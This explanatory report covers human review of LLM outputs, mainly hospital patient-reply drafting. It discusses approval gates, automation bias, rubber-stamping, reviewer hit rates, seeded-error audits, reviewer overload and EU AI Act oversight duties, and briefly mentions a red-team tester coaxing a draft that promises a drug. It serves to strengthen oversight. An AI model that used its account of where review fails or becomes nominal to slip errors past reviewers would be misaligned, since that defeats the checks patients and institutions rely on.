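# Human review and human control of LLM outputs in deployed systems

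## Human review of LLM outputs: terms and points of control

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict, from the words so far, what text is likely to come next. It answers a request by making that prediction repeatedly, adding a short piece of text each time, until the answer is complete. Hospitals, law firms, consultancies, software companies and public offices use LLMs to draft letters, summarise files, write code and answer questions, and they usually promise that a person checks the result. In this check, called human review, someone reads the output and has some power over what happens to it.

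Checking LLM output is harder than proofreading. An LLM produces a likely continuation whether or not the content is true, so an invented court ruling has the same grammar and citation format as a real one. This is usually called hallucination, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define as false or made-up content in the form of fact. LLM text mostly lacks the signs that careless human writers tend to leave, such as a clumsy sentence or a muddled date. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that readers can take fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy. Reviewers often have no single correct answer to check against, either. An older kind of AI system gave one score or label, which somebody could later mark right or wrong, while a letter written by an LLM can be acceptable in many different versions.

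Omissions are worse than false sentences, which a reader can at least see and doubt. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft from UC San Diego Health to a patient whose pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose of a drug available. The draft included an offer to write the prescription and a suggestion to make an appointment to discuss the change. In their own reply, the physician noted that the dose was fairly high, that the pharmacy had said it could not be split, and that there was a risk of side effects. Because the draft mentioned none of these concerns, a reader who checked it sentence by sentence would have found nothing about the dose to correct, and only someone who already had the problem in mind could have noticed the omission.

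### A hospital that lets a model draft replies

Patients write to their clinicians through a portal, a secure website attached to the hospital's electronic health record. Answering takes time, and since 2023 some hospitals have let an LLM write the first draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025) describes how the University Medical Center Groningen, in the Netherlands, did this in 2024. Each incoming message belongs to one of four categories (general questions, results, medications or paperwork), and each category has its own prompt, a standing written instruction. The software adds the patient's message to the prompt, along with items from the chart such as age, allergies, medication list and coming appointments. OpenAI's GPT-4 then writes a draft, which the clinician sees together with the message. OpenAI is a provider because it develops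 the model, and so is Epic Systems, which makes the record software that uses the model. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

People can control this arrangement at five points. The first comes before any draft exists, when the hospital decides whether to have the tool and what to use it for. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for AI in heart medicine, has an oversight body approve the intended and prohibited uses, the patients concerned, a named clinical owner, the measures to monitor, the route for reporting incidents and the procedure for updates before the tool is used. The same list works well for reply drafting, where the kind of message matters a great deal. UC San Diego allowed drafts for messages about refills, results, paperwork and general questions. Ochsner Health, a hospital group in Louisiana, began with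 primary care only and wrote its prompts to keep the model from recommending medication changes, as its clinical innovation officer explained to Lubell (2024) in *Never terse, always on*. The hospital also decides at this point whether to tell patients. *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that UC San Diego's AI governance committee debated this because clinicians already use other shortcuts and the news might worry people, but decided to tell patients.

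Testing before release lets people change every later draft by changing the prompt. In Groningen, a team of medical and technical experts ran each version of a prompt on at least 20 old patient messages per category, and clinicians from the hospital's AI team judged the drafts for correctness, harmfulness and usefulness. They were satisfied after three to six versions. Six other physicians then tried the tool for three months in a dummy copy of the record. Revising the prompts removed faults such as a translation error that turned "hearing loss" into "no ears". Small batches tend to miss rare faults. A fault that occurs in one draft in a hundred has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 drafts.

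A hospital can test on more messages if it works outside the live record. In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) built a closed test environment at Johns Hopkins University that holds 6,941 real messages from 497 patients, with software that masks most names and other identifiers. They showed it to physicians, a nurse, care partners and patient advocates in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. Participants asked for more of the patient's context so that they could judge the outputs, a request that is relevant to any kind of review.

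Once the tool is live, control passes to the clinician who answers the message. The clinician can start from the draft or from a blank reply, and in Groningen the software does not let the clinician send the draft straight to the patient. This is an approval gate, a point in a workflow that nothing passes until a named person agrees. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* reports researchers' advice that hospitals back their written review policy with software that blocks unreviewed messages, and decide who is responsible for the content. Because software can require a click but can't make the clinician read the draft, Ochsner measures the time between opening a message and sending the reply. A very short interval suggests that nobody read the draft.

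Monitoring after release is meant to catch problems that the tests missed and changes that have happened since. Groningen locked its prompts at release, so clinicians used the same instructions that the six physicians had tried, but this does not keep the model itself from changing. *Bridging the gap*, a guide to bringing LLMs into healthcare, warns that performance can shift with retraining or a new version. It recommends periodic audits of outputs, a team that collects users' feedback, and access to earlier versions as a fallback. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists metrics to track, including safety events, response times and override rates. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject, change or replace the model's output. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a low rate may mean that the drafts are good or that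 clinicians are not paying attention.

Withdrawing a system is easier when someone has set the conditions for it beforehand. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists explicit criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a system among the recurring recommendations. Baptist Health South Florida gave up an AI tool that guided patients to a place of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable options existed, the health system's chief digital officer told Becker's Hospital Review for *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. City of Hope, in California, stopped using a commercial documentation tool over security and privacy concerns, which reviewing individual outputs would not have revealed. A reply-drafting tool is easy to withdraw if users can still start from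 a blank reply. UC San Diego's software already reverts to the old process when no draft arrives within four minutes, showing the physician only the message.

### In the loop and on the loop

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must examine an output and approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. In human-on-the-loop monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the process can produce an output without the person. By this test, a system that waits for approval has a human in the loop, while one that allows a short time for a veto and then acts has a human on the loop, though the two screens may look almost alike.

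By this test, the Groningen tool has a human in the loop only for sending. The software assembles the chart items and writes the draft without anyone's approval, and the clinicians have no access to the prompts. UC San Diego has also tried an arrangement in which no one approves the answers before patients see them. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026) let patients ask an assistant about their own test results in a non-production copy of the portal. Apart from initial checks by the team, nobody logged the answers or reviewed them systematically, so this was hardly on-the-loop monitoring either.

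Oversight also differs in when the person can act. A supervisor may follow a live display and intervene at once. Someone who reads the logs every week can correct future behaviour but cannot stop outputs already sent. A third person may never watch, and instead set limits in advance on what the system may do and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux classify all three as "on the loop". For them, elapsed time matters less than whether the person can still stop the particular output. If a batch of letters cannot leave until someone has checked it, a day's delay does not change how they classify the check.

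Some writers add a person over the loop, who sets objectives and monitors aggregate performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining these forms according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval only above a certain value or for vulnerable people, because approving everything is slow and review gets worse as volume grows. The labels describe a person's position in the process but not how well they do the job, so a mandatory sign-off still counts as in the loop when the person signs without looking. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) made the general point, before chatbots were common, that a person may be present and still lack the information or the options to influence the system.

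### What a reviewer can do

A reviewer may be able to approve an output, edit it, reject it, escalate it or stop the system. Few can do all of these, and organisations divide the powers differently. One UC San Diego draft reply to a patient with elbow pain included advice that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, which was clinical advice and outside the tool's scope. The physician made an edit that was close to a rejection, keeping the opening remark about the patient's knee, writing that without an acute injury an x-ray was unlikely to show much, and asking the patient to come in for an examination. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority, under a stated rule. At Ochsner, other members of the care team may review drafts, but questions go to the physician if they need medical decisions beyond a nurse's level or a decision on whether the patient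 needs a visit. A clinician can ignore the drafts, but the hospital's management normally decides whether to switch the tool off for everyone.

The controls described so far are control of an output, in which somebody decides about one particular text. Control of use concerns who may use the system and for what. Groningen gave access only to clinicians who had completed a mandatory online course. Providers also control use, since their staff may examine what customers do with a chatbot and close accounts. Groningen's contracts rule out human review by outside companies such as Microsoft, which hosts the model, so the hospital has to detect misuse itself. Reviewing drafts is a poor way to do this, because the clinician who reviews a draft is also the user of the tool.

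Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. Nominal review, also called rubber-stamping, is sign-off without real scrutiny. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, calls it ceremonial review and attributes it to overloaded reviewers and fluent output. It adds that the right to override is worth little unless the institution will accept the consequences of using it. UC San Diego's notice to patients shows how easily a message can be labeled as reviewed without a real review. By default, the software ends each draft with a line stating that the named physician reviewed and edited the message, so the line is there before anyone has read the draft.

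*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, raises the more basic objection that when a general-purpose model does the analysis itself, checking it properly takes the time and expertise that the model was supposed to free. With a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score, the human adds context and judgement and need not repeat the tool's work. The objection is strong for the summary of a long case file and weaker for a short reply to a patient, because the clinician must read the patient's message anyway, though the chart behind the message can be long.

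Other people look for faults outside daily review. Ethical hacking, usually called red teaming when applied to LLMs, is an authorised attempt to make a system fail so that its owners can fix it. For instance, a tester might pose as a patient and word a message to produce a draft that promises a drug. A focus group is a moderated discussion in which a few chosen people react to a system and to one another. The Johns Hopkins sessions were similar, although they were mainly demonstrations with time for questions.

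### Reviewing in service and rating for training

"Human in the loop" has another meaning in machine learning. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person supplies data from which a model learns. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) uses it for all kinds of human input, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare or criticise a model's outputs, and developers turn these judgements into a reward function, which scores outputs, and then train the model further to score higher.

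People who rate outputs during model training usually judge text that nobody will act on, and one careless rating slightly distorts the model's later behaviour. A reviewer in a deployed system decides whether a particular reply is sent, for example to a patient, so an error the reviewer misses reaches that patient. A single approval can serve both purposes, since developers can train on the approvals that users give. Mitchell and colleagues worry that poor oversight then affects the next model.

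Rating outputs for evaluation is another form of human review. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, three clinicians graded 314 replies, half from the care team and half from a drafting tool, with verdicts such as "Major Editing". Two more clinicians settled the larger disagreements. The grades describe the drafts' quality but don't determine whether patients receive them. For the UC San Diego assistant, "human-in-the-loop audits" are people's periodic checks of an automated grader, which the vendor now runs on thousands of simulated conversations. Answers to patients are not held for these audits.

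### What the evidence can measure

The most important measure of a review step is the hit rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. A second measure is the number of false alarms, which are correct outputs that the reviewer treats as faulty. Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which outputs were faulty, which nobody knows in ordinary service. Experimenters therefore place known faults, called seeded errors, in the review queue. They can then count misses exactly and compare different screens or instructions, but the cases are often invented and the participants often know they are being tested.

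Records from deployed systems have the opposite strengths. They show how often clinicians working under real pressure start from the draft, how much they change and how long they take. When a draft is sent unchanged, though, the records don't show whether it was correct or simply went unread. In a sampling audit, someone later checks a random share of the outputs to estimate how many faults got through, but the estimate includes only faults the auditor can recognise. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that most studies of AI-drafted replies used simulated or de-identified messages, and fewer took place in live records.

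Other sources answer narrower questions. Theoretical models show what a review step would catch if their assumptions held. Legal texts set out what reviewers and their employers must do. Field studies describe how organisations arrange the work, and published procedures describe how organisations say they do it. Providers publish figures on reviews by their own staff, but outsiders can seldom check them. A case report can prove that an error passed a reviewer, and sometimes explain why, but it gives no rate because nobody counted the outputs without errors. Ethical hacking demonstrates that a failure is possible but gives little indication of how often ordinary users will meet it. Focus groups show what people misunderstand or object to, in their own words, but have too few participants to show how common those views are.

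## What theory predicts about a review step

People supervised machines in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits long before language models existed. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, found that this supervision often fails for reasons that have little to do with how conscientious the supervisor is. Much, but not all, of their work applies to a person checking LLM drafts. Combined with elementary probability, it also gives rough estimates of how many faults a review step will miss.

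### Watching a machine that usually works

The classic text is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has two jobs left, which are monitoring the automatic system and either taking over or calling someone more experienced when it fails. Operators of automated systems get little practice in the skills they need to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few, well-timed actions, but timing deteriorates without use. A former expert who has only been monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over. Knowledge fades too, since people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants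 of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Studies of vigilance have found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. There is also a logical difficulty, which leads Bainbridge to call monitoring "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and it is unclear why anyone should prefer that judgement to the computer's.

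The impossible task does not accurately describe the work of a clinician who checks a draft reply. The clinician has the patient's message and chart, does not have to act within seconds, and may know things about the patient that the software never passed to the model. Bainbridge also acknowledges that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The argument about skill applies better, since someone who edits drafts all day writes fewer replies from scratch. A study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites also applies better. Operators in that study performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A reviewer who checks an LLM's summary by reading the whole file is in the same position.

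Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency (monitoring a machine too little). Researchers had mostly studied these two failings separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey's model explains both through attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Physicians and lawyers who review drafts between other duties ordinarily work under these conditions. Making review someone's only job would remove the competition, but that person would then be closer to Bainbridge's operator, who watches a display where nothing happens.

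### Blame and false assurance

A review step also changes who answers for a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology, despite having had limited control over it. One of the cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Newspapers still blamed the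 accident mainly on human error.

Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but they made them with wrong information, in a control room that other people had designed. A few well-known accidents and their press coverage can show that blame shifts to operators in this way, but not how often. Whatever the hit rate, the idea still predicts that a physician whose name is on a message will be held responsible for its faults, whether or not the hospital allowed enough time to find them. UC San Diego's default line about physician review assigns that responsibility in advance.

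*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) uses research on automation to criticize 41 documents, from proposed laws to manuals for risk-assessment tools, that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. The documents rarely cite evidence that such oversight works, and according to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot perform it reliably. Policies that rely on ineffective oversight also make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence for any human oversight it plans, and be forbidden to use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved the justification.

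One can accept much of this and still want reviewers. A reviewer who catches a third of the faults is unreliable but still keeps those faults from reaching anyone. Green's argument is strongest against using review to justify adopting a system that nobody would otherwise trust. It is also based mostly on tools that produce a score or prediction. Reading a page of text is a different task, easier in some ways, since the reader can compare a sentence with its source, and harder in others.

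### Do overseers lose the skill to oversee?

An AI agent is a system that uses an LLM to carry out a series of steps, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, often stopping to ask its user for permission. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to these users and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The argument is that an agent's user is also its supervisor, and receives repeated approval requests along with more plans, records of actions and written reasoning than anyone can read in the time. Users tire of this and stop looking closely at what they approve. They also take short cuts, as when experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, users do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the knowledge they would need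 to spot a bad step, and people who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire it. If the agent's developers then train the next version on users' approvals, the training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, because tired people approve those quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to three alternative views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, which requires following a plan as it unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust, that users seldom read them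 in detail, and that no screen design eliminates the fatigue of a long session. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on human preferences is a weak remedy if people prefer fluent and agreeable answers to ones that make them think.

The reply about search engines is good, but it also limits the thesis, because a draft letter is more like a search result than like an agent's plan. The letter doesn't change while the clinician reads it and has no effect until the clinician sends it. The evidence for lasting damage is also early. It includes studies of critical thinking, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM. Mitchell and colleagues report no measurement of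 the same overseers' hit rate over months of work, which would settle whether overseers get worse, and how fast.

### Telling good from bad, and being ready to reject

A reviewer may have a low hit rate because they have trouble telling faulty drafts from sound ones or because they are reluctant to reject drafts. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each draft arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer rejects or corrects the draft if the suspicion exceeds a certain threshold. Faulty drafts arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some faulty drafts read well and some sound ones look odd. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), and measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty drafts from sound ones. The position of the threshold measures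 how ready the reviewer is to reject.

If suspicion follows a normal distribution of the same width in both groups, and the threshold lies k standard deviations above the average for sound drafts, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − k) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−k),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Take 10,000 drafts of which 200 are faulty, and a reviewer with d′ = 1.5. A threshold of k = 1.93 gives a hit rate of one third and about 260 false alarms. If a manager tells this reviewer to be stricter, and the threshold drops until the hit rate reaches 80%, the false alarms rise to about 2,500. The reviewer is no better than before at telling good from bad and simply stops more of everything. To reach 80% with the original 260 false alarms, d′ would have to rise to about 2.8, which would take better information, more time or more expertise. Counting overrides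 cannot distinguish a stricter reviewer from a more perceptive one. That requires the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together.

The theory also explains why reviewers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. If the same reviewer considers a false alarm as bad as a miss, the threshold that minimizes total mistakes catches about 43% of the faults when one draft in five is faulty. When one in fifty is faulty, the best threshold catches only about 3%, because nearly every draft that looks odd is sound. A reviewer who counted a miss as fifty times worse than a false alarm would catch about 78% even at that rate, but would also stop 23% of the sound drafts. In practice, a false alarm makes extra work for the reviewer straight away, while news of a miss may come weeks later or never, so reviewers tend to raise the threshold with experience.

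Attention also falls when errors are rare. After a long run of good drafts, checking seems like wasted effort, and a reviewer who skims has a lower d′ as well as a higher threshold. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) argues that as models improve and errors become rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain.

### How many faults remain

Let e be the share of outputs that are faulty, c the share that someone reviews, and h the hit rate. Review removes a share ch of the faults, so the residual error rate, the share of all outputs that are still faulty afterwards, is

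e(1 − ch).

The formula holds if the reviewed outputs are faulty as often as the others, and if reviewers correct the faults they notice and introduce no new ones while editing. The table shows the results for 10,000 drafts, 2% of them faulty, with the formula adjusted for flagged drafts. The numbers are illustrative. The hit rate of one third is close to the rate suggested by one experiment, and one minute per draft is a round figure because workloads in deployed systems differ widely.

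| Arrangement | Hours | Faults caught | Faults remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| All drafts, one minute each, h = 1/3 | 167 | 67 | 133 |
| 6,000 drafts chosen at random, one minute each, h = 1/3 | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| 2,000 flagged drafts holding 70% of the faults, three minutes each, h = 0.8 | 100 | 112 | 88 |
| All drafts read by two independent reviewers, one minute each, h = 1/3 | 333 | 111 | 89 |

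Flags can come from a simple rule, such as marking every draft that mentions a dose, or from software that scores drafts for risk. Since flagged drafts are faulty more often than the rest, the formula uses f, the share of all faults that are in flagged drafts, in place of c. With f = 0.7 and h = 0.8, the residual rate is 0.02 × (1 − 0.56), or 0.88%. That is 88 faults per 10,000 drafts, of which 60 are in drafts that nobody opened and 28 are ones the reviewer missed.

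Reading every draft removes a third of the faults, so selective review must reach fh = 1/3 to match it. With h = 0.8, the flags must catch at least about 42% of the faults (f ≈ 0.42). Below that, selective review leaves more faults, although it still takes fewer hours. A hospital with only 100 hours should compare selective review with the random 6,000 instead, in which case flags that catch more than 25% of the faults are enough.

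The hit rate of 0.8 is also an assumption. The rate would plausibly rise, because the reviewer has three times as long per draft and because 7% of the flagged drafts are faulty instead of 2%, which weakens the effect of rarity. But if the hit rate on flagged drafts were below about 48%, reading every draft would leave fewer faults than reading only the flagged ones, even if the flags caught 70% of the faults.

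A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If two people each miss two thirds of 200 faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss four ninths, which leaves 89 faults. Selective review achieves roughly the same result in less than a third of the time. Independence is also the best case one can reasonably hope for. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of 100 easy faults and about 7% of 100 hard ones. One reviewer still catches a third overall, but after two reviewers, 16 easy faults and 87 hard ones remain, 103 in all, even if the two work separately. If both missed exactly the same faults, the second review would catch nothing new and 133 would remain. Omissions are a likely source of shared misses, because neither reader can see a sentence that isn't in the draft. A second person with a different source or specialty should therefore add more than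 a colleague who reads the same text in the same way.

By the same formula, if a better model cuts the share of faulty drafts from 2% to 0.5%, at most 50 faults can remain, even if the reviewer becomes so inattentive that the hit rate drops to zero. Patients are better off than with the older model, which left 133 faults after review. But the hospital is then paying for 167 hours of reading that removes few faults or none, and it may still describe that reading as its safeguard.

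### Measuring a review step

An organisation needs to know its reviewers' hit rate to use these calculations, and it can measure that rate directly by seeding outputs with known errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated hit rate is 60%. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Fifty seeded errors are enough to distinguish good review from nominal review, but not to detect a drop from 60% to 50%. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

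Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Seeding 10,000 drafts with 50 deliberately faulty ones raises the share of faulty drafts only from 2% to about 2.5%, which few reviewers would notice. If every tenth draft were seeded, the results would show how reviewers behave in a test rather than in normal work. The seeded faults also have to resemble real ones, including omissions, since a reviewer who catches every misspelt drug name may still overlook a missing warning. The software must hold back any seeded draft that a reviewer approves, or the test could harm a patient.

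Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses a seeded error, which they call a canary, this could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) propose tracking how often reviewers detect seeded errors, how long they spend on each case, and how often they override or escalate. They want to use these figures to expose "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently.

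A sampling audit measures the error rate that remains after review. If the auditor finds no faults in n outputs that have passed review, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the true rate, with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of finding no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. Finding no faults in 300 outputs therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%.

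A clean audit of 300 drafts is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because the 1% bound still allows 100 faulty drafts in 10,000. An audit of that size also can't distinguish between the arrangements in the table. Full review would leave an average of 4 faults in a sample of 300 and selective review 2.6, a difference that chance could easily hide. The 1% bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor recognises only 80% of faults, the bound rises to 1.25%, and if the auditor recognises only a third, as the original reviewer does, it rises to 3%. Auditors should therefore spend much more time on each draft than daily reviewers do, which is practical for a few hundred drafts.

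### When output outgrows the reviewers

So far the number of drafts has been fixed. Naito argues that in some fields it will grow until review becomes nominal, however good the reviewers are. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that each one needs for a proper check, and C the reviewer time available. Real review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

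If the load exceeds capacity, some outputs go unread or each gets less attention than it needs. In the worked case, suppose the number of drafts doubles to 20,000 while the reviewers still have 167 hours. At a minute per draft, they can read half. They still catch 67 faults, but now out of 400, so they miss 333 instead of 133. Missed faults grow two and a half times while output doubles. Evidence from patent offices suggests that reading every output faster is no better. Promotion cuts the hours examiners may spend on each application, and Naito cites research finding that promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity.

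Naito then compares rates of growth. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows only by a fixed amount, the load must eventually overtake capacity. Adding capacity once postpones that point by surprisingly little. With load growing at 30% a year and no other growth in capacity, doubling the reviewers' hours delays overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4. By the same arithmetic, the selective review in the table, which cuts the hours from 167 to 100, delays it by about two years. Slowing the growth works much better, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito therefore proposes to limit what enters review by capping reviewers' hours and imposing a waiting period, which an identified person must serve, for submissions that are unusually long or numerous. In simulations with assumed values,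 this postponed overload by a median of three years more than strengthening supervision did, so Naito presents it as a way to gain time.

The mathematics is sound, so whether the conclusion holds depends on the assumptions. One is that anyone may submit and that AI makes submitting easy. This fits patent offices, courts and scientific journals. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. However, the theorem requires continuing growth, which a one-month surge does not establish. Naito explicitly excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where volume depends on a caseload that the institution controls. Reply drafting in a hospital is similar because the software writes one draft per patient message, although patients who use chatbots to write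 to their doctors could send more and longer messages.

Another assumption is that capacity cannot grow at the same percentage rate as the load. Hiring probably can't keep up for long, but better software might if it kept reducing the reading that each output needs. Naito objects that when a person is accountable, someone must verify the verifying software too. That is true, but it doesn't require checking every decision the software makes. The organisation can estimate how many faults the software misses by auditing a sample of unflagged drafts, and the sample need not grow in step with the number of drafts. The software and the model may still share blind spots that the auditors also have. Naito also describes the constraint itself as an uncalibrated hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured the load at which review in these institutions becomes a formality.

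Naito argues that AI erring less often than people do does not make nominal oversight tolerable in high-loss fields, because the absolute number of serious failures matters there, and it rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. This is convincing where the additional output is new, as with a surge in patent applications. It is less convincing where an LLM draft replaces a letter that a tired clinician would have written anyway, because the comparison should then include the clinician's own errors.

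Finally, overload makes review nominal only if the organisation insists on releasing every output on time. It could instead let a queue build up, as courts do, or produce less. A hospital whose clinicians cannot keep up with the drafts can switch off drafting for some categories of message. Clinicians then write those replies themselves and lose the time the tool was supposed to save.

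## What laws and official guidance require of human reviewers

Unless something prevents it, an organisation can let overloaded reviewers approve outputs without properly checking them. A growing number of laws require a person to review certain AI outputs, and some describe what that person must be able to do, but they do not specify what share of errors the reviewer must catch. The most detailed rules, in the European Union and California, take effect in 2027 or later, so it is too early to know whether they change how reviewers work.

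### Which LLM uses the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by the risk of their intended use, and its rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk areas of use, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI also counts as high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, regulated by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

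The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for both groups because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Annex III systems must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a screening tool first sold in November 2027 without meeting any of the oversight duties, and it is unclear whether replacing the LLM inside it would count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

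Under the EU AI Act, an LLM that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses claims for public benefits is ordinarily high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, does not include routine letters to patients, a law firm's research or computer code. The Groningen reply tool would probably come under the oversight rules only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification. The Act's most detailed provisions on human review may therefore not apply to much of the review that organisations now promise.

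Article 6(3) also exempts some systems within the listed areas if they do not materially influence a decision, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. The European Commission published draft guidelines on these boundaries, open for comment until 23 June 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft, adding a reviewer does not change a system's classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) adds that a hiring tool can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

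General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes them, which may take more than a line in the terms of service. If the provider has excluded hiring as a use and a company uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the company may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

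### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

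Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For an LLM, this includes knowing that it can invent facts in the same style as true ones, and knowing which languages and kinds of document the provider tested. This knowledge goes out of date when the provider changes the model.

Reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, since a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still not resist it. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that over-reliance arises when other tasks compete for attention, a reviewer who has taken a course on automation bias but still has those tasks will continue to miss errors.

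The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, using the tools available. A reviewer who sees a score of 82 needs to know whether it is a probability, a rank or a measure of similarity between two documents. For written output, it helps to see the source passage beside each claim. Asking the LLM to explain its answer is less reliable, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

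Overseers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A manager's power to cancel the contract next year does not meet this requirement, because it cannot change the case under review. Reversal also depends on timing. For example, a recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the list only until the job is filled.

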